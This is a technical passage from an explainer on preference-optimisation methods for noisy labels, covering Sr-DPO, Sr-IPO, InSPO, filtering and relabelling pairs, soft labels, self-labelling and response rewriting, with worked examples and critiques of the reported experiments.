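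Finally, a stop-gradient makes the optimiser treat $\Delta$ as a fixed number. Without it, the policy could lower the loss by shrinking $\Delta$, learning to favour the rejected response whenever the instruction is present. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) gives the same reason for using a stop-gradient in a related method. In that method, the offset for a pair comes from the margin of another pair with a weaker preference, and without the stop-gradient, training would reward the model for reversing that weaker preference.

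At each training step, the developer draws a batch of pairs and computes the log-probability of every response under the policy and the reference model, first with the plain prompt and then with the instruction added. The first set gives $m$ and the second gives $\Delta$. The optimiser updates the policy through $m$ alone, and the next step recomputes $\Delta$ from the updated policy. The extra model passes lengthened training on one dataset from 16.8 to 20.8 GPU hours, about 24%.

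Like the margin, $\Delta$ starts at zero for every pair and later reflects only what training has changed, so Sr-DPO begins exactly as DPO does. Yu and colleagues describe $\Delta$ as drawing on knowledge inside the model, but it does not directly capture any ability the model had before training to distinguish good answers from bad ones.

### Which pairs gain weight

The gradient weight in Sr-DPO is $\sigma(\lambda\Delta - m)$. The table gives its value at $\lambda = 0.5$ for the correctly labelled Moon pair, with a margin of +2, and for the same pair with the label reversed.

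| Label | Margin | Δ | Weight in DPO | Weight in Sr-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A chosen (correct) | +2 | +1 | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| A chosen (correct) | +2 | +2 | 0.12 | 0.27 |
| A chosen (correct) | +2 | +3 | 0.12 | 0.38 |
| B chosen (wrong) | −2 | −1 | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| B chosen (wrong) | −2 | −2 | 0.88 | 0.73 |
| B chosen (wrong) | −2 | −3 | 0.88 | 0.62 |

A positive $\Delta$ raises a pair's weight and a negative one lowers it. $\Delta$ is positive when the policy's judgement matches the annotator's label, so Sr-DPO shifts training towards pairs where the two already agree. When $\Delta$ equals the margin, the mislabelled pair has 2.7 times the weight of the correctly labelled one, compared with 7.4 times in DPO.

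This helps here because the label is wrong. If the policy had instead learned the misconception and the annotator had correctly chosen A, the margin and $\Delta$ would also be negative, and Sr-DPO would weaken the correction by the same amount. Sr-DPO also only partly protects against wrong labels. As long as $\lambda$ is below 1 and $\Delta$ stays close to the margin, a pair that the model ranks opposite to the label still gets more weight than one it ranks the same way.

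This is quite different from Yu and colleagues' aim, which was to give more weight to pairs with a wide quality gap. The first three rows of the table show how that could work, since the margin is the same in each and the weight rises with $\Delta$. But this works only if $\Delta$ contains information about the gap that the margin lacks, and the method doesn't ensure that it does.

### Sr-IPO: moving a target

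Sr-IPO applies the same refinement to identity preference optimization (IPO), a variant of DPO. A larger margin always lowers the DPO loss, whereas IPO penalises any deviation from a fixed target margin. In the notation used so far, the IPO loss is $(m - \tfrac{1}{2})^2/\beta^2$, so the target is one half.

To derive the new version, Yu and colleagues start from IPO's training objective, which rewards responses that are likely to win a comparison and penalises distance from the reference model. They add a bonus of $\lambda$ times the response's implicit reward under the instruction. The derivation then follows the same steps as for DPO, and replacing the remaining preference term by its average of one half gives

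$$\frac{m}{\beta} = \frac{1}{2\beta} + \lambda\Delta.$$

Training minimises the squared difference between the two sides, again with a stop-gradient on $\Delta$. Multiplying both sides by $\beta$ shows that the target margin is now $\tfrac{1}{2} + \beta\lambda\Delta$ instead of $\tfrac{1}{2}$.

With $\beta$ at 0.1 and $\lambda$ at 0.5, a $\Delta$ of +2 moves the target to 0.6 and a $\Delta$ of −2 moves it to 0.4. These values of $\Delta$ are large for IPO, which keeps margins near 0.5. If $\Delta$ is also about 0.5, the target rises only to 0.525. The gains that Yu and colleagues report for Sr-IPO look large for such a small change. Either the instruction makes $\Delta$ much larger than the margin, or some of the gain is due to chance.

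### What the proof takes for granted

Yu and colleagues prove that a larger $\Delta$ corresponds to a larger true quality gap, but they need two assumptions and a restriction on which pairs they compare.

The first is the assumption that the model can rank every pair correctly. Evidence from real models suggests otherwise. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) found that most leading preference-trained models ranked fewer than 60% of pairs correctly on common datasets. The study counted a pair as correct when the model gave the preferred response the higher probability, so it did not test implicit rewards directly. But it also concluded that DPO is poorly suited to fixing even mild ranking errors in the reference model, and the assumption rules out such errors.

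The second assumption is that the instruction doesn't change which response ranks higher. It must still change the size of the margin, because otherwise the method reduces to the rescaled $\beta$ that Yu and colleagues rejected. They check the assumption by showing that the share of training pairs ranked correctly is similar with and without the instruction, but the correctly ranked pairs may not be the same ones. If both shares were 80%, the two rankings could disagree on as many as 40% of pairs.

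The result applies only to two pairs that share a prompt, and only when one pair's gap contains the other's. Suppose four answers to the Moon question have true qualities of 9, 7, 4 and 2. The proof covers (9, 2) and (7, 4), because the pair with the wider gap has both the better chosen response and the worse rejected one. It does not cover (9, 7) and (7, 2). The result therefore does not apply to any two pairs in a dataset with one pair per prompt, although Yu and colleagues introduce the problem with pairs from different prompts.

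Even where the result holds, it gives no reason to prefer $\Delta$ to the plain margin. Any score that ranks the four answers correctly, including the implicit reward without the instruction, will give (9, 2) a larger difference than (7, 4). The method depends on the distances between responses, but the proof uses only their order.

### The experiments of 2024

Yu and colleagues first trained Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, with DPO and with Sr-DPO on HH-RLHF, a collection of human preferences about helpful and harmless answers. GPT-4 then compared the models' answers. On MT-Bench, whose questions have a follow-up turn, Sr-DPO won 45.62% of its comparisons with DPO and lost 20.62%, which fits 73 wins and 33 losses in 160 verdicts. On the single-turn Vicuna-Bench, it won 63.75% and lost 22.50%, which fits 51 wins and 18 losses in 80. Differences that large are unlikely to be due to chance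 in which questions the benchmarks contain, but they could still reflect differences between individual training runs or biases in GPT-4's judgements.

The four sample verdicts in the paper give some reason to doubt GPT-4's judgements. One prompt asks for an apology email telling a customer that a delayed order has been sorted out. The DPO model's email does so, but the Sr-DPO model's email says that the team is still working on it. GPT-4 preferred the second and praised it for mentioning a review with fulfilment partners, which does not appear in the email. In another example, the Sr-IPO and IPO models both claim that lightning strikes the Earth about 2,500 times a day, when the real number is in the millions. GPT-4 chose the Sr-IPO answer as more thorough and did not point out the error. It picked the longer response in three of the four examples, citing detail each time. Yu and colleagues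 did not correct the win rates for length or have people check the verdicts.

In the second experiment, Yu and colleagues scored the model against answer keys instead of using a judge. They took a version of Mistral 7B already trained to follow instructions and trained it further on UltraFeedback, whose labels come from GPT-4. They then measured its accuracy on six public benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Before | DPO | Sr-DPO | IPO | Sr-IPO |
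|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC (science questions) | 60.41 | 63.05 | 65.27 | 61.86 | 62.46 |
| TruthfulQA (common falsehoods) | 43.73 | 59.30 | 60.30 | 46.03 | 47.87 |
| WinoGrande (common sense) | 74.19 | 78.53 | 80.82 | 79.24 | 79.32 |
| GSM8K (arithmetic problems) | 26.76 | 31.01 | 33.36 | 35.91 | 39.80 |
| HellaSwag (sentence completion) | 82.85 | 84.89 | 85.52 | 82.80 | 83.15 |
| MMLU (academic subjects) | 60.92 | 61.44 | 61.63 | 61.55 | 61.80 |
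| Average | 58.14 | 63.04 | 64.48 | 61.23 | 62.40 |

The refined versions scored higher in all twelve comparisons, by less than 0.1 to almost 4 points. These scores are better evidence than the win rates because GPT-4 did not grade the answers. But the twelve results come from only four trained models, so one lucky training run could raise several scores at once. Yu and colleagues also found that DPO and IPO got worse on four of the six benchmarks as the number of training pairs grew, and that the refined versions declined less.

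The experiment that came closest to testing the idea of a quality gap used 200 random pairs from a version of UltraFeedback that includes GPT-4's scores. The correlation between the trained model's margin and the difference in GPT-4's scores was 0.21 for DPO and 0.26 for Sr-DPO. Both correlations are weak, and with 200 pairs the uncertainty in each is about 0.07. This test also used the margin after training, not $\Delta$. None of the experiments compared the size of $\Delta$ with an outside measure of quality, although the whole method depends on the two being related.

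Some of the reporting is careless. The shares of wins, ties and losses add up to 90% for Sr-IPO against IPO on MT-Bench, and to 104% for Sr-DPO against IPO on Vicuna-Bench. Yu and colleagues also chose $\lambda$ from four values using the first 50 pairs of the HH-RLHF test set, which is poor practice, but the damage is limited because the main results use other questions.

During training on HH-RLHF, the average margin on the training pairs was lower with Sr-DPO than with DPO. Yu and colleagues take this as a sign that the method avoids always widening the margin, but a positive offset should widen it. In the earlier noisy-label example, where 66% of labels favour A, DPO settles at a margin of about 0.7. With $\lambda$ at 0.5 and $\Delta$ equal to the margin, Sr-DPO would settle at about 1.3. Models rarely train for long enough to reach these values, and Yu and colleagues also normalised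 the gradients, which may have cancelled some of the offset's effect. They do not report the values of $\Delta$, so we can't tell which explanation is right.

No independent replication of Sr-DPO was known as of October 2026. Some later work went back to external scores. For example, *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) takes its margins from a separate reward model.

### Would a lower β have done the same?

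The most useful missing experiment is a DPO run with a lower $\beta$. If the instruction makes little difference and $\Delta$ stays close to the margin $m$, then at $\lambda = 0.5$ Sr-DPO gives each pair a weight of about $\sigma(-m/2)$, which is also its weight in DPO with half the $\beta$. Sr-DPO's updates would be twice as large because the stop-gradient keeps the original $\beta$ in front of the gradient, but a higher learning rate in the DPO run would make up the difference.

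Yu and colleagues fixed $\beta$ at 0.1 for all methods and described this as a fair comparison, but it gave Sr-DPO four values of $\lambda$ to choose from and DPO only one value of $\beta$. A $\beta$ of 0.1 may not have been the best choice for the Mistral experiment. In *FocalPO*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained another instruction-tuned Mistral 7B on UltraFeedback with a $\beta$ of 0.01, following the published Zephyr recipe.

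$\beta$ affects both the relative weights of the pairs and the size of the updates. Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, trained a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters at a fixed learning rate and measured how far it moved from the reference model. The distance grew from 0.54 to 0.83 per token when $\beta$ fell from 0.01 to 0.002, consistent with the usual account that a lower $\beta$ lets the policy move further. But at the smallest values of $\beta$, the updates were so weak that the model hardly moved. A fair test of Sr-DPO would therefore tune $\beta$ and the learning rate together.

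The same reasoning may explain why Yu and colleagues found that the win rate first rose with $\lambda$ and then fell. At $\lambda = 1$, with $\Delta$ equal to the margin, every pair keeps a weight of one half however well the policy has learned it, so the loss keeps pushing the policy to widen the margin. Kruzhilov gets a similar loss by letting $\beta$ go to zero in a version of DPO that he rescaled to keep the update size constant, and he warns that this loss restrains the policy less.

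### Should agreement raise a pair's weight?

Whether or not $\Delta$ measures quality, Sr-DPO might help simply by moving weight away from pairs that the model ranks wrongly. Liu and colleagues tested that shift on its own by multiplying the DPO loss by $p^{\gamma}$, where $p = \sigma(m)$ is the policy's probability that the label is right and $\gamma = 0.05$. The weight of a pair with a margin of −2 falls from 0.88 to about 0.71, close to the 0.73 in Sr-DPO, while the weight at +2 stays at 0.12. The method needs no instruction, extra passes or estimate of the quality gap.

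Sr-DPO beat DPO on AlpacaEval 2.0, raising the length-corrected win rate from 48.2% to 54.7% for Llama 3 8B and from 20.6% to 22.5% for Mistral 7B. Liu and colleagues also tried the opposite change, giving misranked pairs more weight than DPO does, and it did worse than DPO. This is not a clean comparison, because the two changes also differ in strength: the second used an exponent of 1 instead of 0.05. Still, it suggests that Sr-DPO's gains could come from the shift in weight, even if $\Delta$ carries no accurate information about quality.

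*Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) argues for the reverse on theoretical grounds. Its offset is largest where the reference model most favours the rejected response, because ordinary training may leave the chosen response less probable than the rejected one on those pairs. For the correctly labelled Moon pair, where the reference model gives B the higher log-probability, that means a harder push towards A. As with DPO's own weighting, this makes sense when the labels are usually right, but Liu and colleagues' approach is better when they are often wrong or the model cannot learn the pair.

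Studies disagree about whether a wide quality gap makes a pair more useful. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) cites two studies that recommend larger gaps and two in which moderate gaps worked better. Even with a perfect estimate of the gap, a developer would still have to decide how to use it.

### Showing the policy the other response

Li, Lan and Qi (2025), in *InSPO*, use the comparison between two responses without estimating a gap. During training, the policy sees the rejected response when it computes the probability of the chosen one, and the other way round. The margin becomes

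$$m = \beta\,\big[\log \pi_\theta(y_c \mid x, y_r) - \log \pi_\theta(y_r \mid x, y_c)\big] - \beta\,\big[\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x)\big],$$

and the rest of the DPO loss stays the same. In Sr-DPO the added text affects only the offset, which the optimiser treats as fixed. In InSPO the optimiser trains the policy through the longer prompt. The reference model sees only the original prompt, so the margin is generally not zero at the first step. It already reflects how far the sight of one response changes the probability of the other. In the Moon example, reading B would make A's closing words more predictable, because both answers end with "so the same half always faces us".

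Li and colleagues prove that the best policy with access to the other response is at least as good as the best policy without it, since a policy can always ignore the other response. But the proof does not cover the finished model in use, when it receives only a prompt. Li and colleagues suggest that the benefit carries over because the same parameters serve both cases, just as a student can learn from worked solutions that are missing from the exam. This suggestion has to be tested by experiment.

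The results are mixed. For Mistral 7B, adding the other response to DPO raised the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 from 26.8% to 29.9%, and the win rate on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts, from 16.3% to 23.9%. For Llama 3 8B, the length-corrected rate stayed at 40.3% while the uncorrected rate rose from 37.9% to 41.1%, so longer answers may account for much of that gain. Averaging the new loss with the ordinary DPO loss raised Llama's length-corrected rate to 44.1%.

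All of these scores come from model judges. Li and colleagues trained their own models for three epochs, or passes through the data, but compared them with models already released by the team behind SimPO, another method. Differences in training set-up could therefore account for part of the gains. The comparison between versions of the new loss avoids most of this problem. For Mistral, the Arena-Hard rate rose to 19.2% when the policy was shown only the rejected response as context, and to 23.9% when each response appeared as context for the other. For Llama, the one-sided version had the better length-corrected rate, 43.4% against 40.3%. Training took 18% to 25% longer than DPO, about the same increase as for Sr-DPO.

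## Dropping and relabelling pairs

The weighting methods keep every pair and every label, but a filter can drop a pair or reverse its label. To decide, the developer uses the model to score both responses and checks whether it prefers the one labelled as chosen. The score can be a grade, a comparison or the margin in implicit reward. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the simplest rule, which is to score the pairs with a reward model and discard those where its scores contradict the label. The policy can replace the reward model, but it may share the annotators' mistakes.

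### What filtering does to the error rate

Suppose a dataset has 10,000 pairs, 2,000 of them mislabelled, and the model picks the better response 70% of the time, whether or not the pair is labelled correctly. Its judgements then disagree with 1,400 of the wrong labels, but also with 2,400 of the 8,000 correct ones. Reversing all 3,800 of these labels makes the 2,400 correct ones wrong and leaves the other 600 errors in place, so the share of wrong labels rises from 20% to 30%. Dropping the 3,800 pairs instead leaves 6,200, of which 600, or 9.7%, are mislabelled.

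Now suppose the model makes many of the same mistakes as the annotators. It still disagrees with 30% of the correct labels, but with only 30% of the wrong ones.

| Treatment | Independent errors | Shared mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10,000 pairs, 20% wrong | 10,000 pairs, 20% wrong |
| Reverse disputed labels | 10,000 pairs, 30% wrong | 10,000 pairs, 38% wrong |
| Drop disputed pairs | 6,200 pairs, 9.7% wrong | 7,000 pairs, 20% wrong |

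With shared mistakes, dropping removes 3,000 pairs without lowering the error rate. In general, dropping lowers the error rate only if the model disputes a larger share of the wrong labels than of the correct ones. Reversing the disputed labels lowers it only if more than half of them are wrong, which requires a better judge when the dataset is cleaner. If 20% of all labels are wrong, the model must dispute wrong labels at more than four times the rate it disputes correct ones. If 5% are wrong, it must do so at more than 19 times the rate.

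### Cut-offs and soft labels

A developer can limit the damage from wrong verdicts by reversing labels only where the model is confident. Suppose the model is very confident in 1,000 of the 3,800 disputes, and the original label is wrong in 700 of those. Reversing these 1,000 labels cuts the number of wrong labels from 2,000 to 1,600. If the developer also drops the other 2,800 disputed pairs, 7,200 remain and 12.5% are mislabelled. That is a higher error rate than after dropping every dispute, but it leaves 6,300 correctly labelled pairs instead of 5,600. The gain disappears if the model is as confident in its wrong verdicts as in its right ones.

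Developers also set hard thresholds on the scores. *DharmaOCR* (2026), which trains small models to read text from images, kept a pair only if the better response scored at least 900 and beat the other by at least 200. It set no upper limit on the gap, reasoning that pairs with a very good and a very bad response are still instructive. *P$^2$-DPO* (2026), which trains models that answer questions about images, set limits at both ends. It took 5,733 self-generated pairs, computed the difference between the reference model's log-probabilities for the two responses, and kept the central 95%. A percentage cut-off like this removes the same share of pairs however noisy the dataset is, whereas a fixed score threshold can remove more pairs from a noisier dataset, but only if scores mean the same thing across datasets.

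Soft labels avoid an all-or-nothing decision. The developer chooses a number $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, which expresses how doubtful the label is, and mixes the losses for the two possible labels:

$$\mathcal{L} = -(1-\alpha)\log\sigma(m) - \alpha\log\sigma(-m).$$

The push towards the chosen response then has strength $\sigma(-m) - \alpha$. For the mislabelled Moon pair, with its margin of −2, the push towards the wrong answer is 0.88 when $\alpha$ is 0, 0.78 when it is 0.1 and 0.38 when it is 0.5. An $\alpha$ of 1 reverses the label completely. Training stops widening the margin at $\log\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}$, the same log-odds formula as in *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels*. This limit is 2.2 for an $\alpha$ of 0.1 and zero for an $\alpha$ of 0.5. At zero, the policy learns to treat the two responses as equals, whereas dropping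 the pair would not push the margin in either direction.

A developer who knows the overall error rate, but not which labels are wrong, can correct the loss without judging any pair. For an error rate $\varepsilon$ of 15%, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends subtracting the reversed loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{-(1-\varepsilon)\log\sigma(m) + \varepsilon\log\sigma(-m)}{1-2\varepsilon}.$$

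The correction adds about 0.21 to the push on every pair, in the direction of its label. More of these extra pushes come from correct labels than from wrong ones, by just enough to make the average push match what clean labels would give. This works only if the labelling errors are random.

The timing of the scoring also matters when the judge is the policy. Every margin is zero at the start of training, and a model that trains for long enough will memorise the wrong labels too. *SeRA* (Ko, Dingliwal and colleagues, 2024) cites evidence that neural networks learn clear patterns before they memorise noise. This suggests scoring pairs after some training but well before the policy has fitted all its training data.

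### Does dropping work better than reversing?

Yeh and Li (2025), in *Clean First, Align Later*, tested dropping and relabelling on the same disputed pairs. They cleaned four preference datasets using several judges, then trained Llama 3 8B on each version and scored its answers with a separate reward model. Five of their methods could either drop pairs or reverse their labels, giving 20 direct comparisons across the four datasets. Dropping scored higher in 16 of them. It beat training on the uncleaned data in 13 of the 20, while reversal did so in only 3.

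The best method on all four datasets was to drop a pair when more than half of six public reward models disputed its label. On PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, dropping the disputed pairs gave a score of 8.5 and reversing their labels gave 3.2, compared with 6.3 without cleaning. Part of that difference may arise because Yeh and Li first trained each model to imitate the chosen responses, so a wrongly reversed label also gave it a worse response to imitate. None of the reward models was the policy being trained, and most were probably more reliable judges than a half-trained 8-billion-parameter model would be. Reversal did badly even with these judges, so self-judgement is unlikely to make it safer.

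Cho and colleagues argue that dropping pairs wastes information, because a mislabelled pair is a good example once its label is corrected. Their method, PLC-DPO, standardises each margin by subtracting a running average and dividing by a running standard deviation. It converts the result into weights for three losses: one for keeping the label, one for reversing it, and one for treating the pair as a tie, which pulls the margin towards zero. Training begins as ordinary DPO, and the corrections are phased in after a warm-up. Even then, a pair whose three weights are nearly equal gets the DPO loss.

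Standardising can make the method favour reversing a pair even when the policy agrees with its label, simply because the pair's margin is below average. Suppose the average margin is 1, the standard deviation is 1.5, the temperature is 1, and the method's settings favour no option in advance. The mislabelled Moon pair gets a weight of 96% for reversal, as it should, but a pair with a margin of +0.25 also gets 58%.

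PLC-DPO won an average of 60.5% of comparisons against DPO over 57 combinations of model, dataset and benchmark. The next-best method won 55.5%. The advantage over filtering is less clear when Claude Sonnet 4.6 judges answers from the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. On AlpacaEval 2.0, PLC-DPO won 56.75% against DPO, and Liang and colleagues' ROPO, which filters pairs and changes the loss, won 56.5%. On the 80 questions of Vicuna-Bench, the rates were 61.25% and 55%, a difference of five questions. Soft, gradual reversal therefore seems to avoid most of the harm that Yeh and Li found in hard reversal, but these results don't show that it beats careful dropping.

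### Should a filter keep small gaps or large ones?

Even if every label were correct, a developer might want to train on only some of the pairs, and researchers disagree about which ones. In *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, Qi, Xu and Jin (2025) keep the tenth of the dataset with the smallest margins. They compute the margins with a trained DPO model and its reference model, then train a different model on the selected pairs. They reason that a margin near zero marks a hard case, and that among non-negative margins the DPO gradient weight is highest at zero.

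The gradient argument doesn't quite fit the procedure, because the gradient weight depends on the margin of the model being trained, not the selecting model's. Qi and colleagues also rank margins by signed value, so the most negative come first. If at least a tenth of the margins are negative, the selected tenth consists entirely of pairs whose labels contradict the selecting model's judgements, and a disagreement filter would drop those pairs.

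The method still did well. The table gives length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0 for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model, with GPT-4o as judge. SDPO, an earlier method, favours large policy margins and pairs that a reward model scores with fairly high certainty.

| Dataset | Smallest margins, 10% | SDPO, 10% | Random 10% | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 17.9 | 16.6 | 16.6 | 17.8 |
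| Skywork | 20.6 | 17.5 | 19.6 | 18.1 |
| UltraFeedback | 18.4 | 16.7 | 17.5 | 18.4 |
| RLHFlow | 19.9 | 18.1 | 18.6 | 18.7 |

Training on the tenth of pairs with the smallest margins beat training on a random tenth on every dataset, but only by 0.9 to 1.3 points, which is about the sampling error of a single score. SDPO never beat the random tenth. Selecting by smallest margin did more than favour long answers. On Skywork, a reward model trained on the longest tenth reached 73.0% on RewardBench, compared with 75.9% for the smallest margins and 71.9% for random pairs.

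SeRA uses the opposite rule. In the first round, Ko and colleagues train the policy on the whole dataset. In each later round, they keep the 70% of pairs with the largest margins according to the policy and replace the other 30% with pairs the policy has written and scored. From the third round, they average the margins over two rounds to limit the effect of bias from either one, so a pair is most likely to be kept if training has widened its margin in both.

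A TinyLlama model with 1.1 billion parameters beat its starting version 74% of the time on AlpacaEval prompts after SeRA, and 65% of the time after repeated DPO without selection, with Claude 3 as judge. When Ko and colleagues swapped 20% or 40% of the labels at random, SeRA's lead over DPO grew, which is good evidence that large margins help to exclude wrong labels. For Mistral 7B, however, SeRA scored slightly below repeated DPO, 87% against 89%, until Ko and colleagues added many more self-written pairs. It is hard to tell how much of SeRA's gain comes from selection and how much from those pairs. A test on HH-RLHF separates the two better. SeRA scored 65.4 without self-written pairs and 66.1 with them, compared with 63.0 for repeated DPO.

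These two rules would conflict if applied to the same dataset with the same judge, because SeRA discards the 30% of pairs with the lowest margins and Qi and colleagues keep the lowest 10%. But the experiments differ in ways that could explain both results. Ko and colleagues score pairs with a policy that has already trained on them, so a low margin means that the policy failed to fit the label, which suggests that the label may be wrong. Qi and colleagues' margins come from a model that need not have seen the pair, so a low margin may only mean that the pair is hard. The amount of data kept also matters, because the top tenth by margin contains mostly easy pairs, while the top 70% still includes many harder ones. Choosing pairs with small margins makes sense when labels are reliable and the budget is small, but not when many labels are wrong. Training on each tenth of the margins separately,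 at several known error rates, would test this explanation.

Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, suggest that the gap between the chosen and rejected responses is the wrong criterion for selecting pairs. They ranked five responses to each prompt with a large external reward model and built pairs from them. When the rejected response was always the worst of the five, improving the chosen response from low quality to the best raised the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 from 25.8% to 36.5%. When the chosen response was always the best, worsening the rejected response raised the win rate only from 33.6% to 36.5%.

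In a further test, improving the chosen responses while keeping the gap about the same added 7.1 to 8.7 points. A wider gap added 3.0 to 4.6 points, but the chosen responses in those pairs were also slightly better. When Pan and colleagues kept the chosen responses identical, the wider gap added only 0.8 to 1.4 points.

These gaps are in the reward model's scores, whereas the small-gap method and SeRA both measure margins in implicit reward, so the results don't contradict either method. They do show a limit of margin-based filters, because a pair of bad answers can have the same margin as a pair of good ones. The implicit reward also leaves out a term that depends on the prompt, so it can't show which prompts have the best chosen responses. *DharmaOCR* addresses this with a minimum score of 900, and a developer using self-judgement could set a minimum verbal score.

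### Spreading labels from a small seed

Relabelling can also start from a few trusted pairs and extend their labels to new ones. In *Spread Preference Annotation*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024) began with 2,000 labelled pairs, 3.3% of UltraFeedback. UltraFeedback's labels come from GPT-4, though the paper describes them as human. The experiment therefore tests how well a small set of labels can be extended to new pairs, regardless of where the labels came from.

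Kim and colleagues first train an instruction-tuned Mistral 7B on the seed data with DPO. The resulting model writes two responses to each of 8,000 new prompts, and the one with the higher implicit reward becomes the chosen response. The model then trains on these pairs, and the process repeats with 20,000 further prompts and then another 30,000. Every round uses the original instruction-tuned model as the reference for labelling. In a separate test of one round, this choice gave a win rate of 15.1%, against 13.7% with the previous round's model as the reference and 12.8% with no reference. SeRA uses the previous round's model, although it also averages over two rounds, which brings it part of the way towards using the original model.

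No one has checked the new labels, so during training the method looks for doubtful ones. After the first 20% of the steps, it flags the 10% of pairs on which the current policy gives the label the lowest probability, and softens their labels with an $\alpha$ of 0.1. The policy descends from the model that assigned the labels, however, and may repeat its mistakes. Kim and colleagues therefore estimate what a more strongly trained model would predict. If $h_\theta$ and $h_{\text{ref}}$ are the raw scores that the policy and the reference model give each possible next token, the estimate is

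$$h = (1+\lambda)\,h_\theta - \lambda\,h_{\text{ref}},$$

with $\lambda$ falling from 1/2 to 1/8 over the three rounds. The estimate needs no extra passes through either model.

The estimate adds limited independence. Without the step that turns raw scores into probabilities, the formula would multiply every margin by $1+\lambda$ and flag exactly the same pairs. The whole difference comes from that step, which subtracts an amount at each token and so tends to penalise longer responses. The estimate may therefore work partly as a correction for length, but it contains no outside information about which labels are wrong.

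The full method raised the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 from 9.0% after the seed to 15.4%. Labelling by PairRM, an external reward model, gave 11.9%, and labelling by the model's written verdicts gave 9.3%. Most of the gain came from the new pairs, since the method reached 14.4% without any search for doubtful labels. Softening those labels raised the rate to 14.7%, and adding the estimate of a stronger model raised it to 15.4%. This last gain is too small to rely on, because results ranged from 13.8% to 16.4% in a two-round test with three different seeds.

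Other models gained less. For Llama 3 8B, the full method raised the uncorrected win rate from 25.4% to 34.8%, but the corrected rate only from 24.2% to 25.0%, so most of the apparent improvement came from longer answers. Self-labelling worked well with a small seed of trusted labels, but larger seeds gave better results. After two rounds with Mistral, seeds of 0.8%, 3.3% and 10% of the dataset gave corrected rates of 10.4%, 16.2% and 18.5%.

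### What a filter removes besides errors

When the model disagrees with a label, either could be wrong. On hard prompts, the model may be close to guessing, and a filter that drops disagreements will then remove about half the pairs even if every label is correct. This leaves fewer hard prompts in the dataset, so the policy gets less training on the prompts where it needs it most.

Filters can also remove correct labels that express an unusual preference. Yeh and Li point out that annotators have different preferences, so there may be no single right label to recover. Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 pairs come from people who prefer brief answers, and the model favours detailed ones. If the model's judgements differ from 80% of those people's labels and 30% of the rest, dropping the pairs where they differ leaves 6,500, of which 200 come from people who prefer brief answers. Their share falls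 from 10% to about 3%. An average win rate will not show this loss, and may rise if the benchmark's judge also favours detail.

The most harmful removals are pairs that people labelled correctly but the model misjudges. If the policy wrongly judges that the Moon does not rotate, a filter will drop the correctly labelled pair that could have fixed this error.

To find out whether a filter helps, a developer should train another model on a random subset of the same size. On Skywork, training on the pairs with the smallest margins beat training on the full dataset by 2.4 points, but training on a random tenth also beat it by 1.5, so more than half of the improvement did not depend on which pairs the filter chose. The developer should also compare results by subject. On the reasoning part of RewardBench, a reward model scored 84% when trained on all of Skywork, 61% when trained on the pairs with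 the smallest margins, and 63% when trained on random pairs.

The developer should also read a sample of the dropped pairs, with the labels and the model's verdicts hidden. In the example with independent errors, a sample of 100 would contain about 37 mislabelled pairs, give or take 5. That is well above the 20% in the whole dataset, so dropping the pairs helps, but below the 50% that would justify reversing their labels. With shared mistakes, the sample would contain about 20 mislabelled pairs, the same as a random sample. Whoever reads the sample has to know the subject, since someone who also believes that the Moon does not rotate will approve of dropping the correctly labelled pair.

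## Rewriting the responses in a pair

If both answers to the Moon question are poor, rewriting can produce a better one for the policy to learn from. Filtering cannot, because dropping the pair or reversing its label adds no new answer. To rewrite, the model drafts an answer, criticises it and revises it in light of the criticism. The revision enters the training data only if it passes an acceptance test.

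Suppose the draft is response B, which says that the Moon does not rotate. A useful criticism would be that we would then see all its sides over a month. The revision might read, "The Moon rotates once per orbit, so the same half always faces us." *Preference-Guided Reflective Sampling for Aligning Language Models* (2024) applies an acceptance test, keeping a revision only if it gets a higher reward than the draft. Many pipelines skip this test and assume that the revision is better.

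### Where the procedure comes from

*Self-Refine* (2023) uses one model with three prompts, for drafting, criticising and revising. In one example, a user wants to take up table tennis, the model criticises its own reply for giving no information about the game, and the next version is more engaging. *A Survey on Test-Time Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) writes step $t$ of the cycle as

$$f^{(t)} = M(x, y^{(t-1)}), \qquad y^{(t)} = M(x, y^{(t-1)}, f^{(t)}),$$

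where $M$ is the model, $x$ the user's prompt, $y^{(t-1)}$ the previous answer and $f^{(t)}$ the criticism. The cycle ends after a set number of steps or when the answers stop improving.

*Constitutional AI* (2022) added training but kept revision separate from preference labelling. In the first stage, Anthropic gave harmful prompts to an assistant trained only to be helpful, and had it criticise and revise its responses according to a list of principles. Anthropic then trained the model to imitate the revisions and discarded the drafts, so the model never trained on a comparison between a draft and its revision.

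The preference pairs came from the second stage, in which the model from the first stage wrote two new responses to each harmful prompt and a model chose between them according to the principles. Anthropic trained a separate preference model on these AI labels for harmlessness and on human labels, which covered only helpfulness. Later methods merged the two stages by using the draft and its revision as a preference pair.

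### Building the pair

A developer can pair a draft with a full revision, change only the faulty part of the draft, or start from a good response and make a worse version of it. In the Moon example, the pairs might look like this.

| Method | Chosen response | Rejected response |
|---|---|---|
| Full revision | Good question! The Moon rotates once in each orbit of about 27 days. Astronomers call this synchronous rotation, and it keeps the same half facing us. | The Moon does not rotate, so the same half always faces us. |
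| Small edit | The Moon rotates once per orbit, so the same half always faces us. | The Moon does not rotate, so the same half always faces us. |
| Worsened response | The Moon turns once on its axis in the time it takes to circle the Earth, about 27 days, so the same half always faces us. | The Moon turns twice on its axis in the time it takes to circle the Earth, about 27 days, so the same half always faces us. |

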